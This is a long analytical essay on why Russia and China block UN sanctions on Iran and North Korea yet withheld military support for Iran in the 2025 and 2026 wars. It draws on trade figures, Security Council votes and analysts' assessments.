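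Iranian oil stopped reaching China only when the US navy blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran Reaches Seven Weeks Without Crude Exports Due to US Hormuz Blockade* (MarineLink, 2026) cites Vortexa, a firm that tracks tankers, as saying that some Iranian crude had left the strait every month even under the harshest sanctions of 2019 and 2020. From mid-July 2026, none got through to China for seven weeks. Secondary sanctions had changed which Chinese firms bought the oil, what they paid and how they disguised it, but not the Chinese government's decision to allow the purchases.

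### Why Russia can gain from Iran's isolation

Russia and Iran both export oil and have enormous gas reserves, so sanctions that keep Iranian energy off the market leave more customers for Russia and raise the price. Russia exports roughly 7 million barrels a day of crude and refined products, so an increase of less than $2 a barrel, sustained for a year, would bring in as much as its entire trade with Iran.

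Iran's partial isolation is of limited benefit to Russia, because the Iranian oil that other buyers shun goes to China at a discount and competes with Russian oil there. China's imports of Russian crude fell by 150,000 barrels a day in 2025, partly because its independent refineries preferred cheaper Iranian oil. A blockade of Iran helps Russian exporters much more, and the Center on Global Energy Policy expected these refineries to buy more from Russia if they lost access to Iranian oil.

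If Moscow cared only about trade, it would therefore support sanctions on Iran's oil, or at least obstruct any deal that lifted them. There is a little evidence of this. In March 2022, when negotiators were close to reviving the 2015 nuclear deal, Russia held up the talks by demanding guarantees for its own trade with Iran. But Moscow had helped to negotiate the original deal, which let Iran's oil back onto the market when prices were already low, and it now rejects the UN sanctions altogether. Rejecting them costs Russian exporters nothing as long as the United States keeps Iranian oil off the market, so Moscow can defend Iran at the UN and still profit from its isolation. Russia's oil interests are compatible with taking Iran's side, but they don't explain why it does so.

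### Trade and votes

Trade is a poor explanation for China's votes on North Korea sanctions, because China supported them when it had more trade to lose and opposed them when it had less. China's trade with North Korea was about $5 billion in 2017, when it voted to ban most of the North's exports. Those exports fell from $1.77 billion that year to $243 million the next. By 2021, with North Korea's border closed against the pandemic, they were worth only $82 million. That year China and Russia proposed easing the sanctions, and in May 2022 they vetoed new ones. Border traders would have welcomed relief, but they had wanted it in 2017 too, when they were losing far more money.

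China's commercial stake in Iran has also changed too little to explain its reversal on UN sanctions. Iran supplied about 9 percent of China's crude imports in 2010, when Beijing voted for Resolution 1929, and about 12 percent in 2025, when Beijing declared that UN sanctions on Iran had ended.

Commerce helps explain what China and Russia were willing to accept. Resolution 1929 did not restrict Iran's oil exports, and Resolution 1737 exempted the Bushehr reactor. Commerce also explains much about enforcement, including why big Chinese banks comply with American sanctions while small refineries ignore them, and why Beijing waited until Washington blacklisted a large refiner before ordering firms not to comply. But the sums are too small, and correspond too loosely to the two governments' votes, to explain why they protect North Korea and Iran in the first place.

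## What Russia and China would lose if Iran's government fell

The risk of refugees and lost trade gives China and Russia fairly weak reasons to protect Iran's government. Analysts of Russian policy more often point to the government that might replace it. Smagin (2026), in *What Does War in the Middle East Mean for Russia–Iran Ties?*, expects a new government would probably be anti-Russian and want to cut ties with Moscow. China has less to fear, because almost any Iranian government would want to sell it oil. The wars of June 2025 and 2026 endangered the Islamic Republic far more than UN sanctions had, and neither China nor Russia fought to defend it.

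### Would a pro-American Iran be worse than a nuclear one?

The bluntest statement of the Russian fear is a second-hand remark by an unnamed Russian diplomat: "A pro-American Iran is more dangerous for us than a nuclear Iran." Georgy Mirsky, a senior Russian expert on the Middle East, repeated it to the Washington Post, and Katz cites it in *Russian Ambivalence About an Iranian Nuclear Agreement*, written weeks before the 2015 deal. Katz notes that Mirsky himself disagreed with it. Fyodor Lukyanov, a prominent foreign policy editor, also disagreed with the many people in Moscow who, he said, saw no reason to help Iran and the United States reconcile. The view clearly existed, but it is hard to tell how many people with power over policy held it.

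*High stakes for Moscow in US play for Iran*, published in The Moscow Times during the Obama years, warned that Iranian gas could compete with Russian gas in Europe and that Western firms could take over Iran's reactor market. Iran had also been a considerate neighbor, and a government that looked to Washington might be less obliging. According to Trenin (2012), in *How the Iran Nuclear Standoff Looks From Russia*, Iran did not try to spread its revolution to the Muslim states of the former Soviet Union, refused to condemn Russia's war in Chechnya, and helped end the civil war in Tajikistan.

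Russia's conduct in 2015 counts against the diplomat's claim. Moscow helped conclude a deal that made an Iranian bomb less likely and a reconciliation with Washington more likely, the opposite of what the claim implies Russia should do. But Lukyanov thought that Iran and the United States would come to terms with or without Russia, and that obstruction would only annoy Tehran. If Russian officials agreed, they had little to lose by helping. Russia also hedged that spring by reviving its canceled sale of S-300 air-defense missiles, perhaps to repair relations with Tehran before Western competitors arrived.

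The deal also left the same government in power. At worst, Russia risked the deal producing an Iran that traded with the West, whereas a revolution might produce one allied with Washington. The Soviet Union bordered a US-allied Iran until 1979, and even bought gas from it.

The Russian scholars Margoev, Tokarev and Ravandi-Fadai reject the comparison in *False Choice Between Pro-Russian and Non-Nuclear Iran* (2024). They argue that Moscow would find a nuclear Iran harder to bargain with, and that accidental use would endanger everyone within range of Iranian missiles, including Russia. They add that if Iran's form of government then changed, Russia would have to reassess the threat. Weapons can outlast the government that built them, so if Russia tolerated the bomb for the sake of a friendly government, it could end up with a hostile nuclear neighbor. Tolerating the bomb makes sense only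 if Moscow is confident that its friends will stay in power, and it has had little reason for that confidence since 2025.

Moscow probably prefers an Iran that is at odds with Washington but not at war with it. In May 2025, the month before the first bombing began, Smagin wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that isolation made Iran a reliable partner for Russia, so an end to sanctions was not in the Kremlin's interests. But he thought a complete failure of the nuclear talks would also be dangerous, because the United States might then attack.

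### Russia's aims and how their order changed

For years, Russian analysts described their country's aims similarly. Topychkanov (2014), in *What Does Russia Really Want in Iran?*, lists four: no Iranian bomb or capability to build one, no Iranian role in spreading nuclear technology to others, no use of force, and no sanctions. Trenin says the two greatest fears are an American war against Iran and a nuclear-armed Iran. He adds that most Russians would find it odd to hear Iran called an ally.

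Arbatov's *Russia and the Iranian Nuclear Crisis* (2006) gives the clearest account of what Moscow would do when these aims conflicted. A former deputy chair of the Russian parliament's defense committee, Arbatov had no doubt that Russia opposed an Iranian bomb, but he saw the practical issue as what Russia would sacrifice to prevent one. He estimated that close to 100 percent of the political elite would reject sanctions or force to stop a small experimental enrichment plant. An overwhelming majority would still reject them if Iran had enough centrifuges to be months from a bomb. If Iran chose to build one, opinion would split, but most would prefer a nuclear Iran to a war. Almost everyone, including liberals, would oppose an American attempt to change Iran's government by force, partly because Russia might one day be a target itself.

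These are one insider's estimates rather than survey results, but they rank avoiding war above preventing a bomb. Opposition to sanctions turned out to be weaker. Arbatov reported in May 2006 that Russia and China had promised to veto any sanctions resolution, but both voted for one that December.

Russia also wanted leverage over Washington, and this could change how it ranked its other aims. Kozhanov (2012), who had served at the Russian embassy in Tehran, calls this leverage the "Iran card" in *Russia's Position on Iran's Nuclear Program*. He argues that Moscow cooled toward Iran when relations with the United States improved and warmed to it when they soured. In 1995 Russia agreed with Washington to stop carrying out its arms contracts with Iran. Between 2006 and 2008, as it quarreled with the United States, it expanded military contacts with Tehran again. In March 2012 President Obama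 signaled flexibility over American missile defenses in Europe, and the next month Russia cooperated at nuclear talks in Istanbul. These are only a few episodes, but they suggest that Russian policy often changed for reasons other than Iran's conduct.

Until 2018 Russia could pursue most of these aims at once. According to *Russia and the Iranian Nuclear Program* (Kovchegin and Mil-Man, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, the 2015 deal restrained Iran, reduced the risk of war, protected Russian business and raised Russia's diplomatic standing. Then the United States left the deal, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made Iran an important military partner. Moscow stopped supporting IAEA resolutions critical of Iran. It blamed the European governments for Iran's conduct and, in advance, for any future Iranian bomb. It also toned down its criticism of Washington, hoping for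 better relations with President Trump.

Kovchegin and Mil-Man do not think Russia now wants Iran to have a bomb. Russia's envoy in Vienna said in March 2026 that Moscow preferred Iran to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But other Russian figures, especially the former president Dmitry Medvedev, have suggested with some relish that American and Israeli attacks will drive Iran toward a bomb. During the June 2025 war, Medvedev appeared to threaten to transfer nuclear weapons to Iran. CSIS's *The Limits of Russia's Friendship* describes this as typical of his rhetoric and unlikely to signal a new policy.

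Two proposals from 2026 show the new order better than the speeches do. In March, Putin reportedly proposed to Trump that Russia take Iran's highly enriched uranium. This would have removed the most dangerous part of the program without weakening the government in Tehran, and given Moscow a valuable role as custodian. Russia also reportedly offered to stop giving Iran intelligence if the United States stopped giving Ukraine intelligence about Russia. Washington rejected both offers. If the second report is right, Moscow was willing to withdraw military help from Iran during a war for an advantage in Ukraine.

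### What China wants from Iran and the Gulf

Iran is one of several Gulf countries that matter to China, and its ordinary trade with China is comparatively small. In 2024, Chinese customs recorded more than $100 billion in trade with Saudi Arabia, a similar amount with the United Arab Emirates, and about $13 billion with Iran. The Iranian figure leaves out oil revenue, but adding all of it would still bring the total to only about half of either neighbor's. Beijing has tried to stay friendly with all three countries. It hosted the talks at which Saudi Arabia and Iran restored relations in 2023, a few months after it angered Tehran by endorsing a Gulf Arab statement on three islands that Iran controls and the Emirates claim.

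China needs stability in the Gulf more than it needs any particular government in Tehran. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues in Foreign Affairs' *Why China Won't Help Iran* that Beijing does not see regime change there as the worst outcome and would work with any new leadership as long as oil kept flowing. She writes that Chinese strategists had been losing faith in Iran since October 2023 because they found it weak and too eager to negotiate with Washington. Hvylya's summary of her argument, *Beijing not opposed to regime change in Iran*, uses the phrase "regime agnostic".

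China opposes regime change by outside powers as a matter of doctrine, as Calabrese (2026) points out in *China in the crossfire*. Beijing objects to the method because it fears the precedent, but it can still do business with the result. The Shanghai scholar Zhao Long (2026) takes a version of this position in *Beyond winning and losing*, writing that China worries less about who gains influence from the war than about damage to its economy and an America that uses force without restraint. According to *What Beijing wants from the Iran war*, a summary of Zhao's article by the Mexican university UDLAP, China refuses to turn its partnership with Iran into a military alliance and shares Washington's interest in preventing proliferation.

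Another possible Chinese aim is to keep the United States busy in the Middle East. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that for two decades China had been winning there without fighting while the Americans fought without winning. The argument fits Afghanistan and Iraq better than a war beside the Strait of Hormuz, which has disrupted China's oil supply. Russia has more to gain because it sells oil and doesn't depend on the strait. *Simmering U.S.-Iran Conflict Is Moscow's Ideal Outcome* (Smagin, 2026) reflects that view.

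### What they did in the two wars

Neither Russia nor China sent forces to defend Iran in June 2025. Russian officials criticized the attacks and offered to mediate. Putin received Iran's foreign minister the day after American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites but announced no military help. China condemned the American strikes. ECFR's *Patience and pragmatism* judged that the strikes had weakened a key Russian ally, though Moscow could expect higher oil prices and less American attention to Ukraine.

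The war that began on 28 February 2026 was a harder test because it started with the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Ten days later, Gabuev and Umarov (2026) wrote in *Why Are China and Russia Not Rushing to Help Iran?* that the attacks had brought the government to the brink of collapse and that neither partner had offered tangible support. Moscow called the attack "unprovoked" aggression, and Putin condemned Khamenei's killing. China first said it was "highly concerned" and asked for an end to the fighting, but its statement contained no clear condemnation, according to the Doha Institute's *Iran's "Friend of Hard Times" and China's Plan B*. By 12 March, China's UN envoy was accusing Washington of a "blatant use of force".

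Russian help followed, mostly in forms that Moscow could deny. *Russia Is Meddling for Meddling's Sake in the Middle East* (Smagin, 2026) reports that Russia began supplying attack drones in March, updated versions of an Iranian design that it had been using against Ukraine. A Ukrainian intelligence assessment, reported by Reuters and carried by Ynetnews, counted at least 24 Russian satellite surveys of the Middle East between 21 and 31 March. The surveys covered 46 sites, including American bases, and Iranian missiles and drones attacked the surveyed bases within days. Ukraine has an interest in exposing Russia, but a Western military source and a regional one told Reuters that Russia had shared images with Iran. The top American general, Dan Caine, also confirmed Russian aid, according to the Middle East Institute's *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (2026). In a call with Trump, Putin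 denied sharing intelligence, according to NDTV's *How Russian Satellite Intel Is Guiding Iranian Strikes On US Forces*.

Accounts differ on whether Russia supplied Iran with heavier weapons. The Middle East Institute wrote in June that Russia had kept delivering fighter jets during the war. As of mid-April, Smagin had found no confirmation that Iran had received either the Su-35 fighters or the shoulder-fired missiles it had ordered. Kovchegin and Mil-Man concluded in June that Russia had withheld everything that could change the military balance.

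Reports since then point to deeper technical help. On 2 December, *Russia Is Fighting This War On Iran's Side, And Trump Knows It* (Shalev, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Russian experts were helping Iran build an engine for an intercontinental missile. Such a missile would take years to matter, so this help would do little to keep the government in power now.

The evidence about China is thinner. *Trump says he does not believe China and Russia help Iran* (Singh, Banco and Landay, 2026) cites two people briefed on American intelligence who said China and Russia had provided satellite imagery for targeting and weapons components. Trump said he did not believe it. The Financial Times reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and used it to watch American bases before and after strikes. Beijing called the story untrue, according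 to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases*. Even if the story is true, a commercial sale made before the war would be weak evidence of what China's leaders decided during it. A Pentagon report quoted by The Watch, an American military publication, found that Beijing was probably reluctant to deepen its modest defense ties with Iran "for fear of diplomatic blowback and sanctions".

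| | Reported supplies in 2026 | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Satellite images, attack drones, drone parts, missile expertise | Its own forces, and weapons able to change the balance |
| China | Satellite images and weapons components | Its own forces, and any promise of defense |

No Russian or Chinese troops or aircraft helped defend Iran, as Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian broadcaster, noted in July. Russia held back even when the bombing hit its own interests. American and Israeli attacks damaged its consulate in Isfahan and wrecked Bandar Anzali, the main Caspian port for its trade with Iran. They also struck the site of the Bushehr nuclear plant four times, forcing Russia to evacuate almost all its staff there. Moscow's response to the Bushehr strikes was its angriest of the war but was limited to statements.

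At the UN, by contrast, both powers protected Iran throughout. On 12 March, two weeks into the war, they tried to stop the Security Council from discussing the Iran sanctions committee and lost the vote 11 to 2, according to Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia, China at UN* (2026). In April and May they backed Iran at the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia proposed replacing criticism of Iran with a condemnation of attacks on nuclear facilities, and the conference ended without an agreed document.

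The June memorandum between Washington and Tehran did not settle the conflict. In early November, Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) still described it as an eight-month war. Iran's government was still in power later that month, when the Russian newspaper Izvestia judged that the most intense phase had passed.

### Why they did not fight for Iran

One reading is that the Iranian government's survival mattered less to Russia and China than outsiders supposed. Yun Sun's account of China supports this. Chatham House's *The Iran war exposes the limits of Russia's leverage* (2026) notes that Russia needs Iran less now that it makes its own drones in quantity. *Russia and Iran* (Middle East Policy, 2026) calls the relationship transactional. In 2012 Trenin put an American war on Iran among Moscow's worst fears. He has now said that an Iranian defeat would be against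 Russia's interests but not a catastrophe, according to Al Majalla's *The US-Iran war is mainly good news for Russia*.

The Iranian government's survival may instead have mattered a good deal to Russia and China, though not enough to risk war with the United States. Smagin thought in March that a direct Russian intervention was out of the question, since the Kremlin also valued its relations with Israel and still hoped for a deal with Trump over Ukraine. Two weeks before the war, RUSI's *Why So Quiet, Putin?* had similarly described Moscow's relationship with Washington as more important than its relationship with Tehran. Most of Russia's forces were tied up in Ukraine anyway. Trump was due to visit China that spring, and Chatham House's *China is playing the long game over Iran* (2026) suggested that Beijing might mute its support for Iran in return for concessions on trade or Taiwan.

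Moscow and Beijing might also have stayed out because they expected the government to survive unaided. Chatham House thought in February that American strikes would probably not bring it down without a full invasion. During Iran's mass protests that winter, Kyiv Post's *Protests in Iran* reported that the Kremlin considered regime change unlikely.

But Russia did not seem confident during those protests. *Russia's Investments in Iran At Risk, Regardless of War's Outcome* (Smagin 2026) reports that Moscow said nothing for more than two weeks and spoke up clearly only after the authorities had crushed the unrest. RUSI attributes Moscow's caution partly to the chance that it would soon have to deal with a new government, as had just happened in Syria.

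The timing of Russia's wartime aid is also evidence against this third reading. If Russia had stayed out because it was confident Iran's government would survive, it should have stepped in when that government looked close to falling. Gabuev and Umarov saw no tangible help in the first ten days, when the danger seemed greatest, and the best-documented Russian surveillance came in late March, after the government had held on. Secret aid often comes to light late, so Russia may have been helping earlier than outsiders knew. Still, the known timing fits better with Russia waiting to see who would win.

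Russia's record in Syria shows that it will sometimes use force to save a client. In 2015 it sent its air force to rescue Bashar al-Assad from rebels who had no aircraft. It did not save him in December 2024, when most of its army was in Ukraine. Moscow's willingness to help thus seems to depend on the resources required and the risks involved, which in Iran included a possible clash with the United States. The most plausible account is that Russia wanted Iran's government to survive, but not enough to accept those demands and risks, and that its survival probably mattered less to China.

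### Refusing to weaken a client and paying to save it

A patron can refuse to sanction a client and also refuse to fight for it without contradicting itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, on the same kind of scale as the earlier example, let V be the value to Russia of the Iranian government's survival. Suppose a new round of sanctions would raise the chance of collapse by 2 percentage points and bring Russia other benefits worth 0.4. Russia will refuse to join if 0.02 × V is more than 0.4, that is, if V is above 20.

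Now suppose that sending the Russian air force would cut the chance of collapse by 20 percentage points but carry a 2 percent risk of war with the United States, and that Russia would lose 1,000 in such a war. The expected loss from war is 20, so Russia will intervene only if 0.2 × V is more than 20, which means V must be above 100. If V is between 20 and 100, Russia blocks the sanctions but leaves Iran to fight alone. It may still send satellite images and drones if it thinks the risk is small.

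UN votes therefore show only the minimum value a patron places on its client. Blocking a resolution takes so little effort that a patron will do it even for a government it would do little to save. The 2026 war also revealed an upper limit on how much Russia and China value Iran's government, which sanctions disputes could not have done. That limit doesn't apply to North Korea, because China fought a war to save the government there and still has a treaty commitment to do so again.

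Iran's leaders can draw the same conclusion about what their partners will do for them. Kovchegin and Mil-Man write that Tehran sees its enriched uranium as a resource that may decide whether the government survives. Before the war, it reportedly rejected a proposal to send the uranium to Russia, preferring to dilute it at home under supervision. Russian and Chinese protection has spared Iran new UN sanctions but has not stopped the bombing, which gives its government another reason to want its own deterrent.

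## When Beijing and Moscow applied pressure, and when they stopped

Russia and China have not always shielded Iran and North Korea. They voted for an arms embargo on Iran in June 2010, and in 2016 and 2017 they voted to ban most of North Korea's exports. A patron that ranks stability above nonproliferation could still vote this way if it thought the sanctions would not harm the client's government, got something valuable in return, or feared that the client would face something worse without them.

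### Iran in 2010

Resolution 1929 passed on 9 June 2010 by 12 votes to 2, with Lebanon abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010). Brazil and Turkey voted against it because they had just persuaded Iran to send some of its enriched uranium abroad and thought sanctions would spoil the deal.

China bargained for months before agreeing to the sanctions resolution on Iran. The International Crisis Group called its approach "delay-and-weaken" and observed that the longer Beijing held out, the better the West treated it. According to RSIS (2010), a Singapore research school, China obtained a resolution that left Iran's energy and trade sectors alone and omitted some Iranian companies and individuals that mattered to China. Washington also delayed its own sanctions and agreed to exempt Chinese companies from future ones, RSIS reports.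 The Diplomat's *China's Troubling Iran Ties* (2010) also says Beijing consented only after the draft left its commercial interests largely untouched. Iran had supplied as much as 15 percent of China's imported oil in some years.

China also had good reason not to defy Washington. Its trade with the United States was $333.7 billion in 2008, twelve times its trade with Iran, according to the Tokyo Foundation. But the China scholar John Garver told the USCC, a US congressional commission, in 2011 that China was voting for sanctions while expanding its investment in Iranian energy as other countries' oil firms left. China's support for sanctions is therefore a weak test of how it ranked regime stability against nonproliferation, because China gave up little and the sanctions posed little danger to Iran's government.

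Russia gave up more. Its relations with Washington had been improving since 2009, when President Obama dropped a plan for missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic. He and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed a nuclear arms treaty in April 2010, and in May the United States lifted sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. But Moscow still had a contract to sell Iran five S-300 air-defense systems, which would have made an Israeli or American air attack on Iran much harder.

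Resolution 1929 did not forbid the S-300 sale. Its missile ban used the definition in the UN's register of conventional arms, which leaves out large ground-to-air missiles. Russia had insisted on wording that would allow the sale, according to Iran Times. Medvedev banned it anyway on 22 September, in a decree that also covered tanks, warplanes, helicopters and ships. Two weeks later the head of a Russian state company announced that the contract was canceled. Iran had bought more than $5 billion of Russian weapons over the previous decade, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Russia is cutting off major arms sales to Iran*.

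The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, concludes that Russia's cancellation of its S-300 contract with Iran was a political decision, not a legal one. *Russia cancels contract to deliver S-300s to Iran* (2010), an analysis by the Warsaw institute OSW, attributes the cancellation to Moscow's wish to keep improving relations with Washington. Rogin (2010), in *How the Obama team convinced Russia not to sell arms to Iran*, reports that the administration offered no explicit trade, though Moscow would expect something in return, and that Kremlin watchers credited Medvedev personally.

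The cancellation left Iran's government easier to attack, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Russia put that government's safety first. It did not directly advance nonproliferation either, because air-defense missiles play no part in enriching uranium. Moscow may also have thought it was reducing the risk of war, since Israel might have bombed Iran before the missiles were in place. The simplest explanation is that Russia valued its relations with Washington more than the Iranian government's safety or nonproliferation, at least while those relations were improving.

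### North Korea in 2013 and 2016–17

North Korea conducted its third nuclear test in February 2013. The Council responded with new sanctions in March, Pyongyang threatened nuclear attacks, and American B-2 bombers flew over South Korea. In April Xi Jinping said that no one should throw a region into chaos for selfish gain. On 7 May the Bank of China announced that it had closed the account of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank.

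A state-owned bank would hardly have made that announcement without official approval, so it was a political signal. But China gave up little by sending it, because the account was probably empty and keeping it open would have put the Bank of China's dollar business at risk. Nobody in Beijing can have thought that closing the account would endanger Kim Jong Un.

The export bans were far more serious, though they had little effect at first. Resolution 2270, of March 2016, restricted coal but exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", and China bought more North Korean coal that year than in 2015. In November the Council set a firm annual limit on coal. China suspended imports of North Korean coal in February 2017, saying they were already close to that year's limit. The Council banned North Korean exports of coal, iron and seafood outright in August, textiles in September, and food and machinery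 in December.

This time China enforced the bans. North Korea's recorded exports to China fell by 86 percent between 2017 and 2018, while China's exports to North Korea fell by only about a third. The Council's bans mostly covered North Korea's exports and restricted much less of what it imported. Beijing cut Kim's income sharply but let most ordinary goods through, as one would expect of a patron that wanted to pressure him but keep him in power.

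Customs figures also overstate the pressure because they leave out smuggling. The UN panel of experts later reported that North Korea had exported about $370 million worth of coal in the first eight months of 2019, much of it by transferring cargo between ships near the Chinese coast. That is more than all of North Korea's recorded exports to China in 2018.

Several things could explain why China became tougher in 2017:

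- **Fear of an American attack.** President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in August and told the UN in September that the United States might have to "totally destroy" it. Jeffrey Feltman, then a senior UN official, recalls in the exchange by Feltman and colleagues that the Chinese were alarmed. They briefed him more fully than any other government did before he visited Pyongyang that December.
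- **A bargain over trade.** Trump said in April that he had offered Xi better trade terms in return for help with North Korea.
- **Anger at Kim.** North Korea fired a missile on the day Xi opened a major summit in May. It tested its largest bomb in September as he was hosting the leaders of Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa.
- **Alarm at the weapons.** The September explosion shook buildings in Chinese border towns, and North Korea had tested its first intercontinental missile in July.

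Fear of Trump fits the change between 2016, when China voted for sanctions but bought more coal, and 2017, when it enforced them. It cannot explain the 2016 votes themselves, because Trump was not yet president. It also fits what happened after 2018, when Kim stopped testing and met Trump, and the danger of war receded. North Korea kept its weapons and went on making material for more, but in December 2019 China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have lifted the bans on seafood and textiles. Tong Zhao (2020), in *China's Dilemmas over Stalled North Korean Denuclearization Talks*, remarked that seeking relief when nobody knew what North Korea would do about its nuclear program made people wonder about China's objectives.

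If China had been concerned mainly with the arsenal, it would have had reason to keep up the pressure until it got something in return. But the draft also fits the trade explanation, because Washington had started a tariff war with China by then and Beijing no longer had a bargain to keep. Chinese officials could also say that they were rewarding a halt in testing. That defense was no longer convincing in 2022, when North Korea resumed long-range missile tests and China still wanted to ease the sanctions.

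### Pressure for the sake of stability

If fear of war drove the Chinese pressure of 2017, China could have applied it while still ranking regime stability above nonproliferation, because a war would have been at least as dangerous to Kim's government as sanctions. Beijing could hope that the pressure would persuade Kim to stop testing and convince Washington that there was an alternative to bombing.

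Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patron cares only about the survival of its client's government. It sees a 10 percent chance that the United States will attack and a 50 percent chance that an attack would bring the government down, so the risk of collapse is 5 percent. New sanctions would cause hardship that adds 2 percentage points to that risk, but would reduce the chance of an attack to 4 percent. The total risk would then fall to 4 percent (half of 4, plus 2), so the patron should support the sanctions even though it places no value on disarmament.

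Suppose that in calmer times the chance of an attack is only 2 percent and sanctions would reduce it to 1 percent. If sanctions would also raise the risk of collapse from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, the same patron now votes against them, even though its priorities haven't changed.

Stability and nonproliferation do not always conflict, so a vote for sanctions is poor evidence that a patron has put nonproliferation first. Pressure meant to prevent a war also tends to stop early. The patron is satisfied when its client stops its provocations and the United States stops threatening the client, which can happen long before the client gives up any weapons.

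American threats of force do not always win Chinese and Russian help. The United States threatened Iran in the spring of 2025 and bombed it in June. China and Russia did not impose their own sanctions in response, and that autumn they rejected the return of UN sanctions. They may have thought that sanctions would not stop an attack, or worried less about Iran's fall than China does about North Korea's. Relations between Moscow and Washington were also much worse than in 2010. Patrons seem to respond to a threat of war with pressure only if they have a great deal to lose from the war and believe that pressure could prevent it.

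### Three conditions for Chinese initiative

Patricia Kim, one of the specialists in the exchange with Feltman, argues that Beijing tends to take the initiative on North Korea only when it fears instability on the peninsula, worries about exclusion from diplomacy that will shape the region, or sees a direct link between its actions and immediate Chinese interests. She was writing only about North Korea, but these conditions can be tested on Iran too.

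| Episode | Fear of instability | Fear of exclusion | Direct link to Chinese interests | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2010 | Some, over an Israeli attack | Some, as a member of the talks | Strong: oil and US trade | Voted for weakened sanctions |
| North Korea, 2013 | Strong in the spring | Little | Some: access to dollars | Closed one bank account |
| North Korea, 2016 | Moderate | Little | Some: hope of avoiding THAAD | Voted for sanctions, bought more coal |
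| North Korea, 2017 | Strong | Little | Strong: US trade and banking | Banned most imports and enforced the bans |
| North Korea, 2018–19 | Falling | Strong | Strong: influence over Kim | Held five summits, sought sanctions relief |

China applied the most pressure in 2017, when two of the conditions were strong. But both were also strong in 2018 and 2019, when China instead moved closer to North Korea. Xi first met Kim Jong Un in Beijing in March 2018, six years after Kim took power and within weeks of Trump agreeing to a summit with Kim. Xi and Kim met four more times by June 2019. Fear of being excluded from the talks gave Beijing a reason to improve relations with North Korea, because punishing it was unlikely to secure China a place in them.

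The conditions help predict when China will act, but not whether it will press its client or court it. Fear of instability can lead to either, depending on whether Beijing thinks the danger comes from an American attack or from the weakness of the North Korean government. The third condition is also very broad. An analyst could find a Chinese interest behind almost any past decision by Beijing, so the condition is most useful when the analyst names the interest in advance.

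### The vetoes of 2022 and 2024

On 26 May 2022, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have cut North Korea's oil limits by a quarter. The other 13 members of the Security Council voted in favor, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*. In 2017, China and Russia had both voted for Resolution 2397, in which the Council promised to restrict North Korea's oil further if it launched another intercontinental ballistic missile. By the American count, North Korea fired 23 ballistic missiles in the first five months of 2022, six of them intercontinental. Jamestown notes that this was the first veto of new sanctions on North Korea since the Council began imposing them in 2006.

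China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, argued that ten sanctions resolutions had not solved the problem. He blamed Washington for failing to reciprocate when North Korea took steps to reduce tension in 2018. He also complained about American strategy in the Indo-Pacific and American cooperation on nuclear submarines, which he called a proliferation risk. Russia's ambassador called tighter sanctions inhumane. China and Russia offered to support a presidential statement, which expresses the Council's view but imposes nothing. Japan's representative found these reasons unconvincing. He recalled the unanimous vote for Resolution 2397 and said such inconsistency undermined the Council's credibility.

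Rivalry with the United States explains China's reluctance to press North Korea since 2022 better than fear of collapse does. China had less reason to help Washington, and the threat of an American attack, which had made pressure look useful in 2017, had largely gone. Fear of collapse may have played some part. North Korea had closed its borders for more than two years and announced its first COVID-19 outbreak two weeks before the vote, so a cut in fuel would have come at a bad time. But China did not become more willing to press Kim when the outbreak passed. Andrew Yeo of Brookings, another participant in the exchange, wrote in 2025 that Kim's rule appeared more stable than ever and that China was still reluctant to push him.

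Russia's veto in March 2024 had a more specific cause, its arms trade with North Korea. Since 2023 North Korea had been sending Russia shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine, in breach of UN sanctions that Russia had voted for, and the panel of experts had begun to report on the shipments. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which the Council had approved unanimously for 14 years, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favor.

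The Russian representative said that the panel printed biased information and that sanctions on North Korea, unlike those on other countries, had no end date. Moscow had asked for a clause under which all the sanctions would expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Five governments called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and Russia (Japan's Mission to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). Lederer (2024) notes that Russia had repeatedly agreed to the same monitoring.

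Russia did this mainly because it needed North Korea's ammunition. Another year of the panel's reports would not have endangered Kim's government, so protecting it had little to do with the decision. By July 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence chief was estimating that North Korea supplied 40 percent of the ammunition Russia used. That dependence gave Moscow a reason to shield North Korea whether or not it feared Kim's fall.

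China's abstention is harder to interpret. China's representative still named denuclearization as the purpose of the sanctions, but said that they "should not be set in stone". Feltman thinks China put its relationship with Russia ahead of nonproliferation. But China did not have to vote to preserve that relationship or end the panel, because Russia's veto was enough. By abstaining, Beijing avoided both a quarrel with Moscow and a public vote against monitoring, which suggests that it still cared how its nonproliferation record looked.

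### How denuclearization disappeared from the summits

Analysts disagree about when China dropped "denuclearization" from its official statements. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) says this happened after July 2023, but China's representative used the word in the Security Council eight months later. China omitted it much more consistently from September 2025, beginning with its account of Xi's meeting with Kim. That October, China's premier, Li Qiang, attended a military parade in Kim Il Sung Square that included nuclear missiles.

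After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that he and Xi had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". Davenport (2026), in *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization*, reports that when reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether this was accurate, the spokesman did not confirm it and said that China's policy had "continuity and consistency". Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the American account false and said that Beijing had told Pyongyang directly what the two leaders discussed.

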